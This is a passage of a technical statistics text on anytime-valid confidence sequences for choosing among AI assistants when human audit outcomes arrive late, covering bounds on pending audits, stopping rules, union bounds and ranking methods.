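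The running error on the requested record, taken in order of submission, is a martingale however long reviewers take. Even if the company learned every pending outcome just before it drew the next case, the expected value of the next corrected score would still be $\theta$, because each case is drawn independently of the earlier ones.

The company may base its decisions only on the returned record. The proof still holds because the returned record is part of the requested record, so these decisions use only information that the requested record contains. The company may switch assistants in response to returned outcomes, or lower its audit probability because the queue is long, as long as it records the new probability before the coin toss.

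The earlier intervals hold at every evaluation, but calculating them requires the outcomes of all audits requested so far, including those that have not yet come back. The company needs intervals that it can calculate from the outcomes it has received.

### Bounding the pending outcomes

Ao and colleagues keep every evaluation in the denominator, sum only the residuals that have returned, and widen the interval by the most that the pending residuals could contribute.

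For one candidate with $N$ evaluations and $P$ pending audits, let $\mu_R$ be the mean residual and let $w_R(N)$ be the half-width of its confidence sequence without delay. Define

$$R_N = \sum_{i \le N} \frac{A_i}{\pi_i}(Y_i - F_i), \qquad Q_N = \sum_{i \text{ pending}} \frac{1}{\pi_i}(Y_i - F_i).$$

The company can compute the difference $R_N - Q_N$, which contains only returned residuals.

*Proof.* On the requested record, the earlier argument gives $|R_N/N - \mu_R| \le w_R(N)$ at every $N$, except with the permitted error probability. A residual lies between −1 and 1 and an audit probability is at least $p$, so each pending term is at most $1/p$ in size and $|Q_N| \le P/p$. By the triangle inequality,

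$$\left|\frac{R_N - Q_N}{N} - \mu_R\right| \le \left|\frac{R_N}{N} - \mu_R\right| + \frac{|Q_N|}{N} \le w_R(N) + \frac{P}{pN}.$$

The cheap scores arrive immediately, so their confidence sequence needs no change. The union bound over sequences and candidates also stays the same, because the bound on $Q_N$ holds with certainty and adds nothing to the error probability.

With 50 pending audits, a floor of 0.1 and 10,000 evaluations, the added width is $50/(0.1 \times 10{,}000) = 0.05$. This is small compared with the worst-case half-width of 0.54, but larger than the half-width of 0.030 obtained using observed squares with a good judge.

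The proof makes no assumption about which audits are pending. If failures take longer to come back, $Q_N$ consists mostly of negative terms and the returned sum is too high, but never by more than $P/p$. Even a reviewer who held back every failure could not make the interval invalid, though it would stay wide.

The bound requires an accurate count of pending audits. Suppose the company cancelled every review still open after 4 units and treated those answers as unaudited. In the example above, it would cancel exactly the failures. Assistant 1's estimate would tend to $0.58 + 0.7 \times (1 - 0.58) = 0.87$ instead of 0.70. A cancelled audit must therefore stay in $P$ permanently, unless another reviewer completes it.

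### Halving the added width

Ao and colleagues stop at $P/(pN)$. A short extra step, which is our own, at least halves it. The company already knows the cheap score and the audit probability of each pending answer. Since $Y_i$ lies between 0 and 1, the missing term satisfies

$$-\frac{F_i}{\pi_i} \;\le\; \frac{Y_i - F_i}{\pi_i} \;\le\; \frac{1 - F_i}{\pi_i}.$$

This range has length $1/\pi_i$, while the earlier bound allowed for a range of $2/p$. If the company adds the midpoint $(\tfrac12 - F_i)/\pi_i$ to its sum for each pending answer, the remaining error per answer is at most $1/(2\pi_i)$. The added half-width becomes

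$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \text{ pending}} \frac{1}{2\pi_i} \;\le\; \frac{P}{2pN}.$$

In effect, the company counts each pending audit as half a success until the result arrives. In the example with 50 pending audits, the added width falls from 0.05 to 0.025.

The saving is larger when most pending audits had probabilities above the floor $p$. At the company's usual audit rates of 5% and 15%, three quarters of its audits have $\pi = 0.15$. If both groups take equally long to review, $1/\pi$ averages 10 over pending audits, compared with $1/p = 20$. With 50 pending audits and 10,000 evaluations, the original correction is 0.10 and the recentred one is 0.025.

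The same step applies to the queue in which failures take 5 units. At time 10, the company has submitted ten answers, and on average 6.3 successes and 1.5 failures have returned, leaving 2.2 pending. The share of successes among the ten answers is therefore between $6.3/10 = 0.63$ and $8.5/10 = 0.85$. This range includes the true share of 0.70, and its centre, 0.74, is closer to that share than the 0.81 calculated from the returned outcomes alone.

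The correction works the same way when the company replaces the cheap score with a fitted prediction $m$. For a pending answer, Ao and colleagues keep $m$ at the value it had when the company submitted the answer.

The narrower intervals based on observed squares need more care. With the worst-case clock, $w_R(N)$ depends only on $N$, but the observed-squares clock includes the squares of the pending scores, which the company doesn't know. It can still compute limits that are certain to enclose the right interval. In the notation of the empirical-Bernstein proof, one score $H$ with weight $\lambda$ contributes

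$$\lambda H + \phi(\lambda B)\frac{(H - c)^2}{B^2}$$

to the numerator of the upper limit. The slope of this expression in $H$ is at least $\lambda - 2\phi(\lambda B)/B$, because $H - c$ is never below $-B$. That is positive whenever $\lambda B \le \tfrac12$. The upper limit is therefore highest if every pending answer succeeds, and by symmetry the lower limit is lowest if every one fails. The company can calculate both cases and report the outer limits. This requires weights fixed in advance, since otherwise the unknown outcomes would also affect later weights.

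### Using only completed prefixes

In their review-queue simulation, Ao and colleagues use another method, which adds no correction. They list each candidate's evaluations in order of submission and use only the completed prefix, meaning the scores before the first pending audit. Unaudited answers are complete at once, but their scores aren't used until all earlier audits have come back.

For example, suppose Assistant 1 has run 1,000 times and the audits of answers 700 and 850 are pending. The interval uses answers 1 to 699. If the outcome for answer 850 arrives first, the interval does not change. Once the outcome for answer 700 arrives, the interval uses answers 1 to 1,000, if no newer audits are pending.

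*Proof.* Let $C_n$ be the interval that the first $n$ corrected scores would give without delay, and let $n(t)$ be the length of the completed prefix at time $t$. With probability at least $1 - \alpha$, every $C_n$ contains $\theta$. In that case, $C_{n(t)}$ contains $\theta$ at every $t$, however $n(t)$ is determined. The company can calculate $C_{n(t)}$ because the first $n(t)$ scores are all complete.

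The intervals hold simultaneously at all lengths, so the length $n(t)$ can depend on the outcomes themselves, as it does when failures take longer to come back.

This method also works with weights that adapt to the data. The weight for evaluation $n$ may depend on the outcomes of evaluations 1 to $n-1$, even if some of them came back after the company had run evaluation $n$. All of those outcomes belong to the requested record before evaluation $n$, and the company knows them by the time evaluation $n$ enters the prefix. The audit probability, however, can depend only on outcomes that have already returned when the company runs evaluation $n$, because the company has to toss the coin immediately.

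Outcomes that come back while a slow earlier review is still pending are temporarily left out of the interval, but the company may still use them to choose the next assistant or to set audit probabilities.

### Which of the two is narrower

Bounding the pending outcomes widens the interval for every pending audit, wherever it sits in the sequence. Using only the completed prefix avoids this widening, but a single old audit that is still pending can exclude thousands of later scores. The table compares the half-widths after 10,000 evaluations with 10% uniform auditing, a mean squared residual of 0.05, and the fixed weights that Ao and colleagues use. The last column combines the two methods.

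| Pending audits | All evaluations, pending outcomes bounded | Completed prefix | Best cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| The latest 50 | 0.055 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| One, from evaluation 1,000 | 0.031 | 0.15 | 0.031 |
| The latest 50 and the one from evaluation 1,000 | 0.056 | 0.15 | 0.032 |

The latest 50 audits are spread over about 500 evaluations, so ending the prefix at evaluation 9,500 loses very little. But if the audit of evaluation 1,000 is misplaced, the prefix has to end before that evaluation, which discards most of the data. The same missing audit adds less than 0.001 to the other interval.

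The company can combine the two methods by choosing any evaluation $n$ as a cut-off, ignoring everything after it, and bounding the audits still pending before it. In the last row, the best cut-off is near 9,500, with one pending audit to bound. The company may pick the cut-off after looking at the results, because all the intervals $C_n$ hold simultaneously and each bounded interval contains its $C_n$. This combination is also our own, and it uses the same permitted error as either method alone.

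### Separate streams for a fixed lag

Both methods rely on fresh draws. If pending outcomes carry information about the next one, adding them to the record changes the next outcome's expected value. The martingale on the requested record then no longer measures the error the analyst cares about.

Outcomes also arrive late in forecasting. *Sequential Confidence Sets for Coverage-Constrained Conformal Model Selection* (Li and Zhu, 2026) compares forecasting systems that predict a range for a future value, such as an electricity price. It measures how often the value falls outside each system's range, based on the chance of such a miss when the system issued the forecast. For a forecast $h$ days ahead, the outcomes of the next $h - 1$ days arrive first and give a lot of information about the final one.

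Li and Zhu split the forecasts into $h$ interleaved streams. With a lag of 5 days, the first stream contains forecasts from days 1, 6 and 11, the second contains those from days 2, 7 and 12, and so on. Within a stream, each outcome is known by the time the system issues the next forecast. Code each outcome as 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. The difference between this value and the probability of a miss at the time of the forecast then has mean zero given the stream's record, so an ordinary confidence sequence applies within each stream.

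Each stream gets a share of the permitted error probability. All the boundaries then hold together by the union bound, and the total error is at most their sum by the triangle inequality. Dividing that sum by the number of resolved forecasts gives the interval for the average miss rate. If the forecasts carry different weights, the total weight replaces the count.

The split is expensive. If the clock $V$ divides evenly over $h$ streams, and each stream uses the best straight-line boundary for its share, the sum is

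$$h\sqrt{2\,\frac{V}{h}\log\frac{2h}{\delta}} = \sqrt{h}\,\sqrt{2V\log\frac{2h}{\delta}}.$$

For $h = 5$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 2.7 times the boundary for a single stream. The errors in different streams would partly cancel if they were independent, but the triangle inequality allows for the case in which they all have the same sign. A company that draws its cases at random has no reason to use this wider boundary. It might need to if it scored consecutive days of live traffic and each day's outcome depended on the previous ones.

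### An error that is not a martingale under any filtration

In the company's evaluation, the requested record gives a martingale for every candidate, but online experiments with delayed outcomes don't always allow this. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (Lindon and Kallus, 2026) studies experiments in which users enter over time and a coin flip assigns each to treatment or control. The treatment may change whether a user ever buys something, when, and for how much.

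The target is the difference in total revenue by time $t$ between two hypothetical worlds, one in which every user so far received the treatment and one in which none did. The analysis treats each user's two possible purchases and their times as fixed, so only the assignment is random. The estimate weights each observed purchase by the inverse probability of the user's assignment.

For one group at a time, the error is a martingale if the record reveals each user's assignment at the moment when that user would have bought in the group under study. Nobody can observe this record in full, because it includes the times of purchases that never happened, but it can still be used in a proof. Lindon and Kallus compare this choice with two others. Revealing the assignment when the user enters is too early, because it makes the later change in the error predictable. Revealing it when the user actually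 buys can be too late. If a control user would have bought earlier under treatment, the error for the treatment group changes at that earlier time, before the record shows the assignment.

The right moment differs between the two groups, so the two martingales live on different records. One might hope that some other record would work for the difference. Lindon and Kallus rule this out with a property that every martingale $X$ with finite variance and $X_0 = 0$ must have. For $s \le t$,

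$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_s, X_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[X_s\,\mathbb{E}[X_t \mid \text{record at } s]\right] = \mathbb{E}[X_s^2] = \mathrm{Var}(X_s).$$

The expressions at the two ends of this equation don't involve the record, so if they differ for some process, that process is not a martingale under any filtration.

One user is enough to make them differ. Suppose the user would spend 1 dollar at time 1 under treatment and 1 dollar at time 3 under control, and a fair coin decides the assignment. At time 2, the true difference is 1. The estimate is 2 if the user received the treatment and 0 otherwise, so the error is $+1$ or $-1$. At time 4, the true difference is 0 and the estimate is 2 or $-2$, so the error is $+2$ or $-2$. The covariance of the two errors is 2, but the variance of the first is 1. An error of $+1$ at time 2 means that the user received the treatment, so the error is certain to be $+2$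 at time 4. Any record that includes the error at time 2 also contains this information.

Lindon and Kallus derive the general formula for the covariance and show that the equality fails except in special cases where the terms cancel. They therefore build one confidence sequence per group, give each sequence half of the permitted error, and add the half-widths. The guarantee is asymptotic, unlike those of Ao and colleagues. Despite the union bound, the result in large samples is no wider than a boundary based on the usual upper limit for the variance of the difference, which would not be valid here. With equal assignment, it can be up to 29% narrower, with the largest reduction when nearly all the variance comes from one group.

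The company avoids the problem because it runs one candidate on each case. No coin toss affects the errors of two candidates at different times, and all the running errors are martingales on the same requested record. This would no longer hold if the company randomly assigned live customers to assistants and compared the total number of problems solved by a given date. The target would also change. In Lindon and Kallus's experiments, a purchase that hasn't happened by time $t$ counts as zero by definition, whereas a pending audit has an outcome the company hasn't seen yet.

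### Combining evidence from different records

A confidence sequence is unusually robust to changes in the record of available information. Its guarantee concerns the probability that all the intervals contain the truth, which is the same whichever record an observer uses. The gambler's wealth used to construct the sequence is less robust to such changes.

Suppose a gambler starts with 1 dollar and bets on one audit to test whether the mean is 0.7, which it is. The gambler's wealth becomes 1.3 dollars after a success and 0.3 after a failure. The bet is fair, since $0.7 \times 1.3 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 1$. But if successes come back after 1 unit of time and failures after 5, then at time 2 the gambler has 1.3 dollars with probability 0.7 and still has the original dollar otherwise. A gambler who stops at time 2 therefore has an expected wealth of 1.21 dollars, because any loss has not yet been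 settled.

The confidence sequence remains valid when audit outcomes are delayed, because Ville's inequality bounds the probability that the wealth ever reaches a given threshold, and delay doesn't add new wealth values. Delay can still matter when a company averages the wealth from several evaluations into one measure of evidence, because the average is meaningful only if the wealth from each evaluation has an expected value of at most 1 when the company stops.

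Choe and Ramdas, in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (2024), study this problem in general. Evidence that is valid for stopping rules based on one record can fail for rules that use a richer one. Their remedy is to apply a function called an adjuster to the highest wealth so far. One adjuster is $\sqrt{M} - 1$, where $M$ is that maximum. By Ville's inequality, $\mathbb{P}(M \ge x) \le 1/x$, so

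$$\mathbb{E}[\sqrt{M}] - 1 = \int_1^\infty \frac{\mathbb{P}(M \ge x)}{2\sqrt{x}}\,dx \le \int_1^\infty \frac{dx}{2x^{3/2}} = 1.$$

The adjusted value is safe at any time, including times that depend on delays, but it is much smaller. A maximum of 441 dollars counts as only 20. A company that reports confidence sequences and combines them by a union bound doesn't need the adjustment.

### When the company can stop

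Valid intervals may still be too wide for a timely decision. If every audit returns within $D$ rounds and the company runs one evaluation per round, at most $D$ audits are pending at any time. The correction is therefore at most $D/(pN)$, where $N$ is the number of evaluations of one candidate. This bound shrinks faster than the rest of the interval, which narrows roughly like $1/\sqrt N$. With $D = 50$ and $p = 0.1$, the bound is 0.05 after 10,000 evaluations and 0.005 after 100,000.

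The correction does not shrink to zero if a constant share of audits never returns. With 10% auditing and a floor of 0.1, losing 1% of audits leaves a recentred correction of 0.005 however long the evaluation runs. If reviewers can handle only 80% of requests, the correction stays near 0.10, and the company may never distinguish two assistants that are five points apart. Completed prefixes do better in this second case if reviewers work in order of submission. The prefix then keeps growing and covers about 80% of all evaluations, and the interval is only about 12% wider than it would be without delay. When audits are lost, the prefix stops growing at the first lost audit, so the company has to set a deadline after which another reviewer takes over.

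The two 2026 versions of the paper by Ao and colleagues make different assumptions about delay:

| | March version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Valid intervals and a limited chance of a wrong choice | No assumption about delay | No assumption about delay |
| Finishing | Delay independent of the outcome, a bound on the chance of long delays, a finite budget, and the same requests with and without delay | Delays below a fixed maximum, a unique best candidate, and continued runs of every candidate |
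| Conclusion about time | A limit on the extra waiting time, with high probability | Certain to stop eventually, but no limit on when |

In the March version, Ao and colleagues compare the stopping time $\tau_0$ of a run without delay with that of a run with delay. Let $h(d)$ bound the chance that an audit takes longer than $d$ units, and let $T$ be the largest number of evaluations the budget allows. They choose $d^*$ so that $h(d^*) \le \eta/T$. By the union bound, every outcome requested by $\tau_0$ is back by $\tau_0 + d^*$ with probability at least $1-\eta$, and they conclude that the delayed run has then stopped by that time. For delays with $h(d) = e^{-d/10}$, a budget of 20,000 evaluations and $\eta = 0.05$, this bound on the extra wait is about 129 units.

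The last step of this argument needs a rule that uses earlier intervals as well as the current one. At $\tau_0 + d^*$, the company has all the outcomes from before $\tau_0$, but it has also requested new audits, some of which are pending. If it uses only the current interval for each assistant, with the pending-audit correction, intervals that were barely separated at $\tau_0$ may overlap again. The conclusion holds for completed prefixes if the company keeps the running intersection of its intervals, because each prefix then includes everything up to $\tau_0$, and intervals that have separated stay separated. The counting step uses only the bound $h$, so the assumption that delay is independent of the outcome may be stronger than necessary. That assumption would also exclude the November version's review queue, where failures take longer.

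The versions also differ on cost. The March version states that delay leaves the monetary cost unchanged, which is true for a given sequence of requested audits. But a company that chooses assistants based on returned outcomes would choose differently if the outcomes came later, and it keeps paying for evaluations and audits while it waits. The November version states that bounded delays leave the cost of each audit unchanged but can change later choices, the number of audits and the total cost.

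## Comparing many candidates at once: the union bound and the stopping rule

Each interval so far is for one assistant's audited mean. To choose among four assistants, the company needs all four intervals to contain their means, because a single interval that misses can make the wrong assistant look best.

### Dividing the permitted error

Let $\delta$ be the error probability the company allows for the whole comparison. Ao and colleagues divide $\delta$ equally among the $K$ candidates, then split each candidate's share equally between its cheap-score sequence and its residual sequence. Each of the $2K$ sequences may therefore fail with probability $\delta/(2K)$, which for the four assistants is the 0.00625 used earlier.

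*Proof of simultaneous coverage.* Suppose no sequence ever misses its mean. Then the estimate for each candidate is never off by more than its two half-widths added together, so every interval contains its $\theta_k$ at every evaluation. By the union bound,

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{some interval ever misses}) \le \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\frac{\delta}{2K} + \frac{\delta}{2K}\right) = \delta.$$

The union bound holds even though the sequences here are not independent. A candidate's two sequences come from the same answers, and adaptive choices link the candidates, since a bad start for Assistant 1 may send more evaluations to Assistant 2. Even if the four intervals were independent, each could have an error of only 0.0127 instead of 0.0125.

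A single interval for the whole corrected score gets the candidate's full share, $\delta/K$.

### Why the winner is probably right

Write $L_k$ and $U_k$ for the lower and upper ends of candidate $k$'s current interval. The leader $\hat k$ is the candidate with the highest average corrected score. The company stops and chooses the leader when

$$L_{\hat k} > U_k \quad \text{for every other candidate } k.$$

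*Proof of correctness.* If every interval contains its audited mean when the company stops, then for every rival $k$

$$\theta_{\hat k} \ge L_{\hat k} > U_k \ge \theta_k,$$

and the leader is the best candidate. Choosing a wrong winner therefore requires at least one interval to miss, which happens with probability at most $\delta$.

The company used the data to decide which assistant to run, which one to call the leader and when to stop. These choices don't invalidate the proof because the intervals hold at every number of evaluations. The assistant with the highest average has often been lucky, so its average tends to be too high, but its interval already allows for this. The proof would hold even if a manager picked the next assistant on a hunch, and it also holds with the intervals for delayed audits.

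The guarantee covers only runs that stop. A procedure that never stops would satisfy it without picking a winner, so the company also needs to know how long a decision will take.

### The price of more candidates

The number of candidates affects the half-width only through a logarithm. The table shows half-widths after 10,000 evaluations per candidate, with 10% uniform auditing and the judge whose mean squared residual is 0.05. Both intervals cover the whole corrected score. The observed-squares column uses the best constant weight for each $K$.

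| Candidates | Error share of each | Half-width, worst-case clock | Half-width, observed squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0125 | 0.49 | 0.030 |
| 40 | 0.00125 | 0.54 | 0.037 |
| 400 | 0.000125 | 0.58 | 0.043 |

Going from 4 to 400 candidates widens the worst-case interval by about 18%. The logarithm in the doubling-block boundary rises from 11.7 to 16.3, and the half-width grows with its square root. The increase is small because more than half of the 11.7 comes from the error share of the time block.

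The observed-squares interval has no time blocks. When the number of candidates $K$ grows from 4 to 400, its logarithmic term, $\log(2K/\delta)$, rises from 5.1 to 9.7, and its half-width grows by 44%. Each candidate would need about 1.9 times as many evaluations to restore the original precision, which is still little extra work compared with running 396 more candidates.

### How long the intervals take to separate

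Let $w_k$ be candidate $k$'s total half-width and $k^\star$ the best candidate. If all intervals hold, the lower end for the best candidate is at least $\theta_{k^\star} - 2w_{k^\star}$, and the upper end for a rival is at most $\theta_k + 2w_k$. The company is therefore certain to have stopped once

$$2(w_{k^\star} + w_k) < \theta_{k^\star} - \theta_k \quad \text{for every rival } k.$$

The factor of 2 allows for the worst case, in which the best candidate's estimate is too low by its full half-width and the rival's is too high by the same margin. Estimates are usually much closer to the truth, so the company usually stops when the two half-widths add up to roughly the gap.

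Assistants 1 and 2 are 0.05 apart. If their half-widths are equal, each must shrink to 0.0125 to meet the worst-case condition, though about 0.025 is enough with typical estimates. With observed squares and 10% auditing, reaching these half-widths takes about 170,000 and 45,000 evaluations of each assistant, respectively. Even 45,000 evaluations require about 4,500 human reviews per assistant.

Half-widths shrink roughly like $\sqrt{\log(K/\delta)/N}$, so the number of evaluations grows like $\log(K/\delta)$ divided by the squared gap. Halving the gap quadruples the work, while squaring the number of candidates at most doubles the logarithm. In the March version, Ao and colleagues state a bound on the expected cost of their procedure,

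$$\sum_{k \ne k^\star} \frac{\log(K/\delta)}{\Delta_k^2}\left(\frac14 + \frac{1}{p^2}\right)(c_F + c_Y\bar\rho),$$

up to constants and $\log\log$ factors. Here $\Delta_k$ is the gap between candidate $k$ and the best, $c_F$ and $c_Y$ are the prices of an evaluation and an audit, and $\bar\rho$ is the average share of evaluations that the company audits. The middle factor comes from the worst-case clocks for the cheap score and the residual. For the four assistants, the gaps are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.20, and the smallest accounts for 85% of the sum.

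They also prove that, under regularity conditions, the cost of any procedure with error at most $\delta$ grows at least like $\log(1/\delta)$ as $\delta$ shrinks. In their normal example, this cost is also inversely proportional to the squared gaps. For a fixed number of candidates, a better procedure can therefore improve only the constants. But with a floor of 0.1, the middle factor is about 100, so better constants could reduce the cost a lot.

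### Which assistant to run next

Running all four assistants equally often wastes evaluations on those that are clearly worse. Suppose that after 10,000 evaluations each, the estimates equal the true means and the half-widths are about 0.055. Assistant 1's interval then starts at 0.645. The intervals for Assistants 3 and 4 end at 0.605 and 0.555, so both can be ruled out. Only Assistant 2's interval, which reaches 0.705, still overlaps Assistant 1's and prevents a decision.

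The leader-and-challenger rule, known as LUCB (for "lower and upper confidence bound"), directs evaluations to the assistants whose intervals still overlap. In each round the company runs the leader and the challenger, which is the rival whose interval has the highest upper end. A rival can become the challenger because its estimate is high or because it has had few evaluations and its interval is still wide. In the running example, Assistants 3 and 4 would need only a few thousand evaluations each, while Assistants 1 and 2 would need about 45,000.

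The March procedure uses only this rule, and it can run forever. Suppose Assistant 1 is the best, and Assistants 2 and 3 tie for second place. An early run of failures could push the upper end of Assistant 1's interval below the mean that the other two share. From some point on, Assistants 2 and 3 are always the leader and the challenger, so Assistant 1 gets no more evaluations and its estimate can't recover. The intervals for Assistants 2 and 3 never separate as long as both contain the shared mean.

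This happens only if Assistant 1's interval misses, so its probability is below $\delta$. But the probability is above zero, which makes the expected cost infinite. The March cost bound therefore fails in this case unless the company caps the length of the run.

In the November version, Ao and colleagues add forced exploration, in which the company also runs every candidate once in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. Each candidate's count then grows without limit, its average converges to its audited mean, and its half-width shrinks to zero. If one candidate is strictly best, the intervals must eventually separate, so the company stops with probability 1 and picks that candidate with probability at least $1-\delta$. Their theorem does not bound the cost.

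After $r$ rounds, the leader-and-challenger rule has used $2r$ evaluations, and forced exploration has added about $K\sqrt r$ more. Over 10,000 rounds, the rule uses 20,000 evaluations, and forced exploration adds about 400 for four candidates or 40,000 for 400. The stopping proof requires only that every candidate's evaluation count keeps growing, so a company with many candidates could explore less often. For example, evaluating all 400 in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would add 5,600 evaluations over the same period.

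### Ties and tolerances

If two candidates tie for best, both their intervals contain their shared true value whenever coverage holds, so neither interval's lower end can exceed the other's upper end. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the company never stops, even with forced exploration.

The remedy is to accept any candidate within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the best. The company stops when

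$$L_{\hat k} \ge U_k - \epsilon \quad \text{for every other candidate } k.$$

If every interval contains its true value, $\theta_{\hat k} \ge L_{\hat k} \ge U_k - \epsilon \ge \theta_k - \epsilon$, so the leader is at most $\epsilon$ worse than any rival. The error probability is still at most $\delta$. The run also ends even if candidates are tied. Because the leader has the highest estimate, $U_k - L_{\hat k}$ is at most the sum of the two half-widths, $w_k + w_{\hat k}$, and the company must stop once this sum is at most $\epsilon$ for every rival $k$.

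A tolerance also reduces the number of evaluations needed when there is no tie. With typical estimates, Assistants 1 and 2 need about 45,000 evaluations each at zero tolerance, 31,000 at a tolerance of 0.01 and 12,000 at 0.05. At 0.05, however, Assistant 2 would also be an acceptable choice. The company should set the tolerance in advance, based on how large a loss in quality it would accept.

### An interval for the difference on shared cases

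Comparing separate intervals ignores the fact that some questions are hard for every assistant. If two candidates answer the same case and an audit scores both answers, the company can estimate their difference directly from

$$F_i - F_j + \frac{A}{\pi}\left[(Y_i - F_i) - (Y_j - F_j)\right].$$

This has mean $\theta_i - \theta_j$, by the same argument as for the corrected score. We conclude that candidate $i$ is better if the interval for the difference lies entirely above zero.

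Suppose the company audits everything, and Assistant 1 alone succeeds on 7% of cases, Assistant 2 alone on 2%, and they have the same outcome on the rest. The difference in outcomes has variance $0.09 - 0.05^2 = 0.0875$. If the assistants were tested on separate cases, their variances would add up to $0.21 + 0.2275 = 0.4375$, so pairing reduces the number of cases needed by a factor of about five.

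The worst-case clock does not reflect this gain. The corrected difference can lie anywhere between $1 - 2/p$ and $2/p - 1$, a range twice that of one corrected score. With this clock, the half-width for the difference is therefore about the sum of the two separate half-widths. To benefit from pairing, the company has to build the clock from observed squares.

The error must also be divided among pairs of candidates. If the company only wants to find the best candidate, it can choose wrongly only if one of that candidate's $K - 1$ rivals falsely appears better. The company can therefore give each one-sided comparison an error of $\delta/(K-1)$, even though there are $K(K-1)$ ordered pairs.

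If two candidates give the same answer to a query, no label can change the difference between their scores, so the query does not need an audit. In the replay with 385 banking queries, all four configurations gave the same prediction on 338, so only the other 47 labels could affect the comparison.

### One label for several candidates

Some audits produce a label for the case itself, such as the customer's true intent, which the company can use to score every candidate's answer. Ao and colleagues call such a label a shared reference. The company chooses a bundle of candidates, draws a case, runs every candidate in the bundle on it, and then decides whether to buy the label.

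The label must not depend on which candidates are in the bundle, and running one candidate must not affect another's answer. We can't use a reviewer's verdict on one answer to score the others. A judgment that answer A is better than answer B applies only to that pair.

The purpose of sharing labels is to collect the evidence at the lowest cost. In an example by Ao and colleagues, two candidates have audited means of 0.6 and 0.4. The company has to rule out two alternatives, one that changes only the first mean and one that changes only the second. Ruling out each alternative requires one unit of evidence, and each audit of the candidate whose mean it changes provides $h$ units. The judge's scores carry no information.

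With separate audits, the company needs $1/h$ audited evaluations of each candidate, which cost $2(c_F + c_Y)/h$ in total. With shared labels, $1/h$ cases are enough for both candidates. Each case requires two evaluations and one label, so the total cost is $(2c_F + c_Y)/h$. At one cent per evaluation and twenty cents per label, a shared case costs 22 cents, compared with 42 cents for two separately audited evaluations, a saving of 48%. The saving approaches half as labels become more expensive, even though the outcomes in this example are independent.

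Ao and colleagues also calculated the lowest possible cost in a model with three candidates. Allowing bundles reduced this cost by 1% to 20% when outcomes were independent and by 19% to 57% when they were correlated, with larger savings at higher label prices. For this calculation, they assumed that the true probability model belongs to a known finite list. The confidence sequences for the corrected score are valid without that assumption, and they remain valid with shared labels because the union bound allows any dependence between candidates.

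### Ranking every candidate

A company may want the whole ranking, perhaps because the best assistant is too expensive to deploy everywhere. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* (Gu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents SERPANT, a method for ranking models from human preferences between pairs of answers. For each ordered pair of models, a gambler bets that the first is better. If it is not, the gambler's expected wealth is at most 1 at any stopping time. A process with this property is called an e-process.

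SERPANT certifies that one model beats another when the wealth for that pair reaches $K(K-1)/\alpha$. Ville's inequality and a union bound over all ordered pairs keep the probability of ever making a false claim (the family-wise error rate) at or below $\alpha$. With $K = 4$ models and $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is 240. SERPANT uses a tournament to choose which pair to compare next, and an extension identifies the top $k$ models.

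Preferences measure something different from audited means. Suppose one assistant always scores 0.6, and another scores 0.5 on 60% of cases and 1 on the rest. Reviewers who prefer the higher-scoring answer choose the first assistant 60% of the time, but the second has the higher mean, 0.7.

In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) rank models by their mean scores on a common set of items. They start with every possible ordering, including those with ties. Each ordering contradicts certain claims of the form "$i$ is better than $j$". If the ordering is true, the wealth from betting on each contradicted claim has an expected value of at most 1, and so does the average of these wealths. They eliminate an ordering when this average reaches $1/\alpha$, and report only what all the remaining orderings have in common.

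Only one ordering is true, so a false report requires eliminating it, which has probability at most $\alpha$ by Ville's inequality. The method therefore needs no union bound over orderings. It certifies everything that SERPANT's threshold would certify from the same wealths, and sometimes more, because evidence that $i$ beats $m$ and $m$ beats $j$ also supports $i$ over $j$.

Eight models already have 545,835 possible orderings, so for larger sets Khosravi and Huo use integer programming or a faster approximation. They can stop evaluating a model once they have settled the question about it, such as whether it belongs in the top three. Until then, the method needs that model's score on every item, so it does not handle selective audits in its current form.

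### Keeping every candidate that may be best

When the evidence doesn't yet identify a single winner, the company can report a shortlist. *Sequential model confidence sets* (Arnold, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows how to construct one that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, contains all the best models at every time, including any tied for best.

For each model, the procedure averages the wealths from betting that the model is worse than each of its rivals. It then takes the mean of these averages within every group of models that includes this one, and removes the model from the list when the lowest group mean reaches $1/\alpha$.

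The average wealth of the group of models that really are best has an expected value of at most 1 at any stopping time. If one of these models leaves the list, the lowest average among all the groups containing it has reached $1/\alpha$, so the average for the group of best models must have reached $1/\alpha$ too. By Ville's inequality, the probability that any of the best models leaves the list is therefore at most $\alpha$.

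The company can also make a shortlist from the intervals it already has by keeping every candidate whose upper end is at least as high as the highest lower end. If every interval contains its true value, the shortlist includes the best candidate and any that tie with it.

Arnold and colleagues designed their method for forecasters whose quality may change, so "best" can mean three things: the lowest expected loss on every day, the lowest running average on every day, or the lowest running average today. In one of their simulations, a forecaster is ideal from Monday to Saturday but slightly worse than some rivals on Sundays. No forecaster is best every day, but this one always has the lowest running average. The three meanings coincide for assistants that don't change and answer fresh draws from one population. If a vendor updates a model, an assistant can return to the list after leaving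 it only under the third meaning.

The shortlists can be long. In two simulations with 49 forecasters and one best, the shortlists never excluded the best forecaster but still averaged 8 to 10 members after 1,000 outcomes.

### Detecting that something is wrong somewhere

After choosing an assistant, the company may want an alarm if the assistant's quality departs from an agreed standard in any of $k$ customer groups. Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026), in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, test the global hypothesis that no group deviates. Such a test can detect a deviation sooner than testing each group separately. But rejecting the global hypothesis doesn't reveal which group is responsible, so this kind of test can't select the best candidate.

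The usual method, a Bonferroni correction, runs one betting game for each of $k$ groups and raises the alarm when the largest wealth reaches $k/\alpha$. This does not combine weak evidence spread over many groups. With 100 groups and $\alpha = 0.05$, the largest wealth must reach 2,000, while the product or the average of the wealths needs to reach only 20. If every gambler has 1.10 dollars, the product is about 13,800, so it raises the alarm and the Bonferroni correction does not. If one gambler has 2,000 dollars and the others have 0.90 each, the product is only 0.06, but the largest wealth and the average, which is 20.9, both reach their thresholds.

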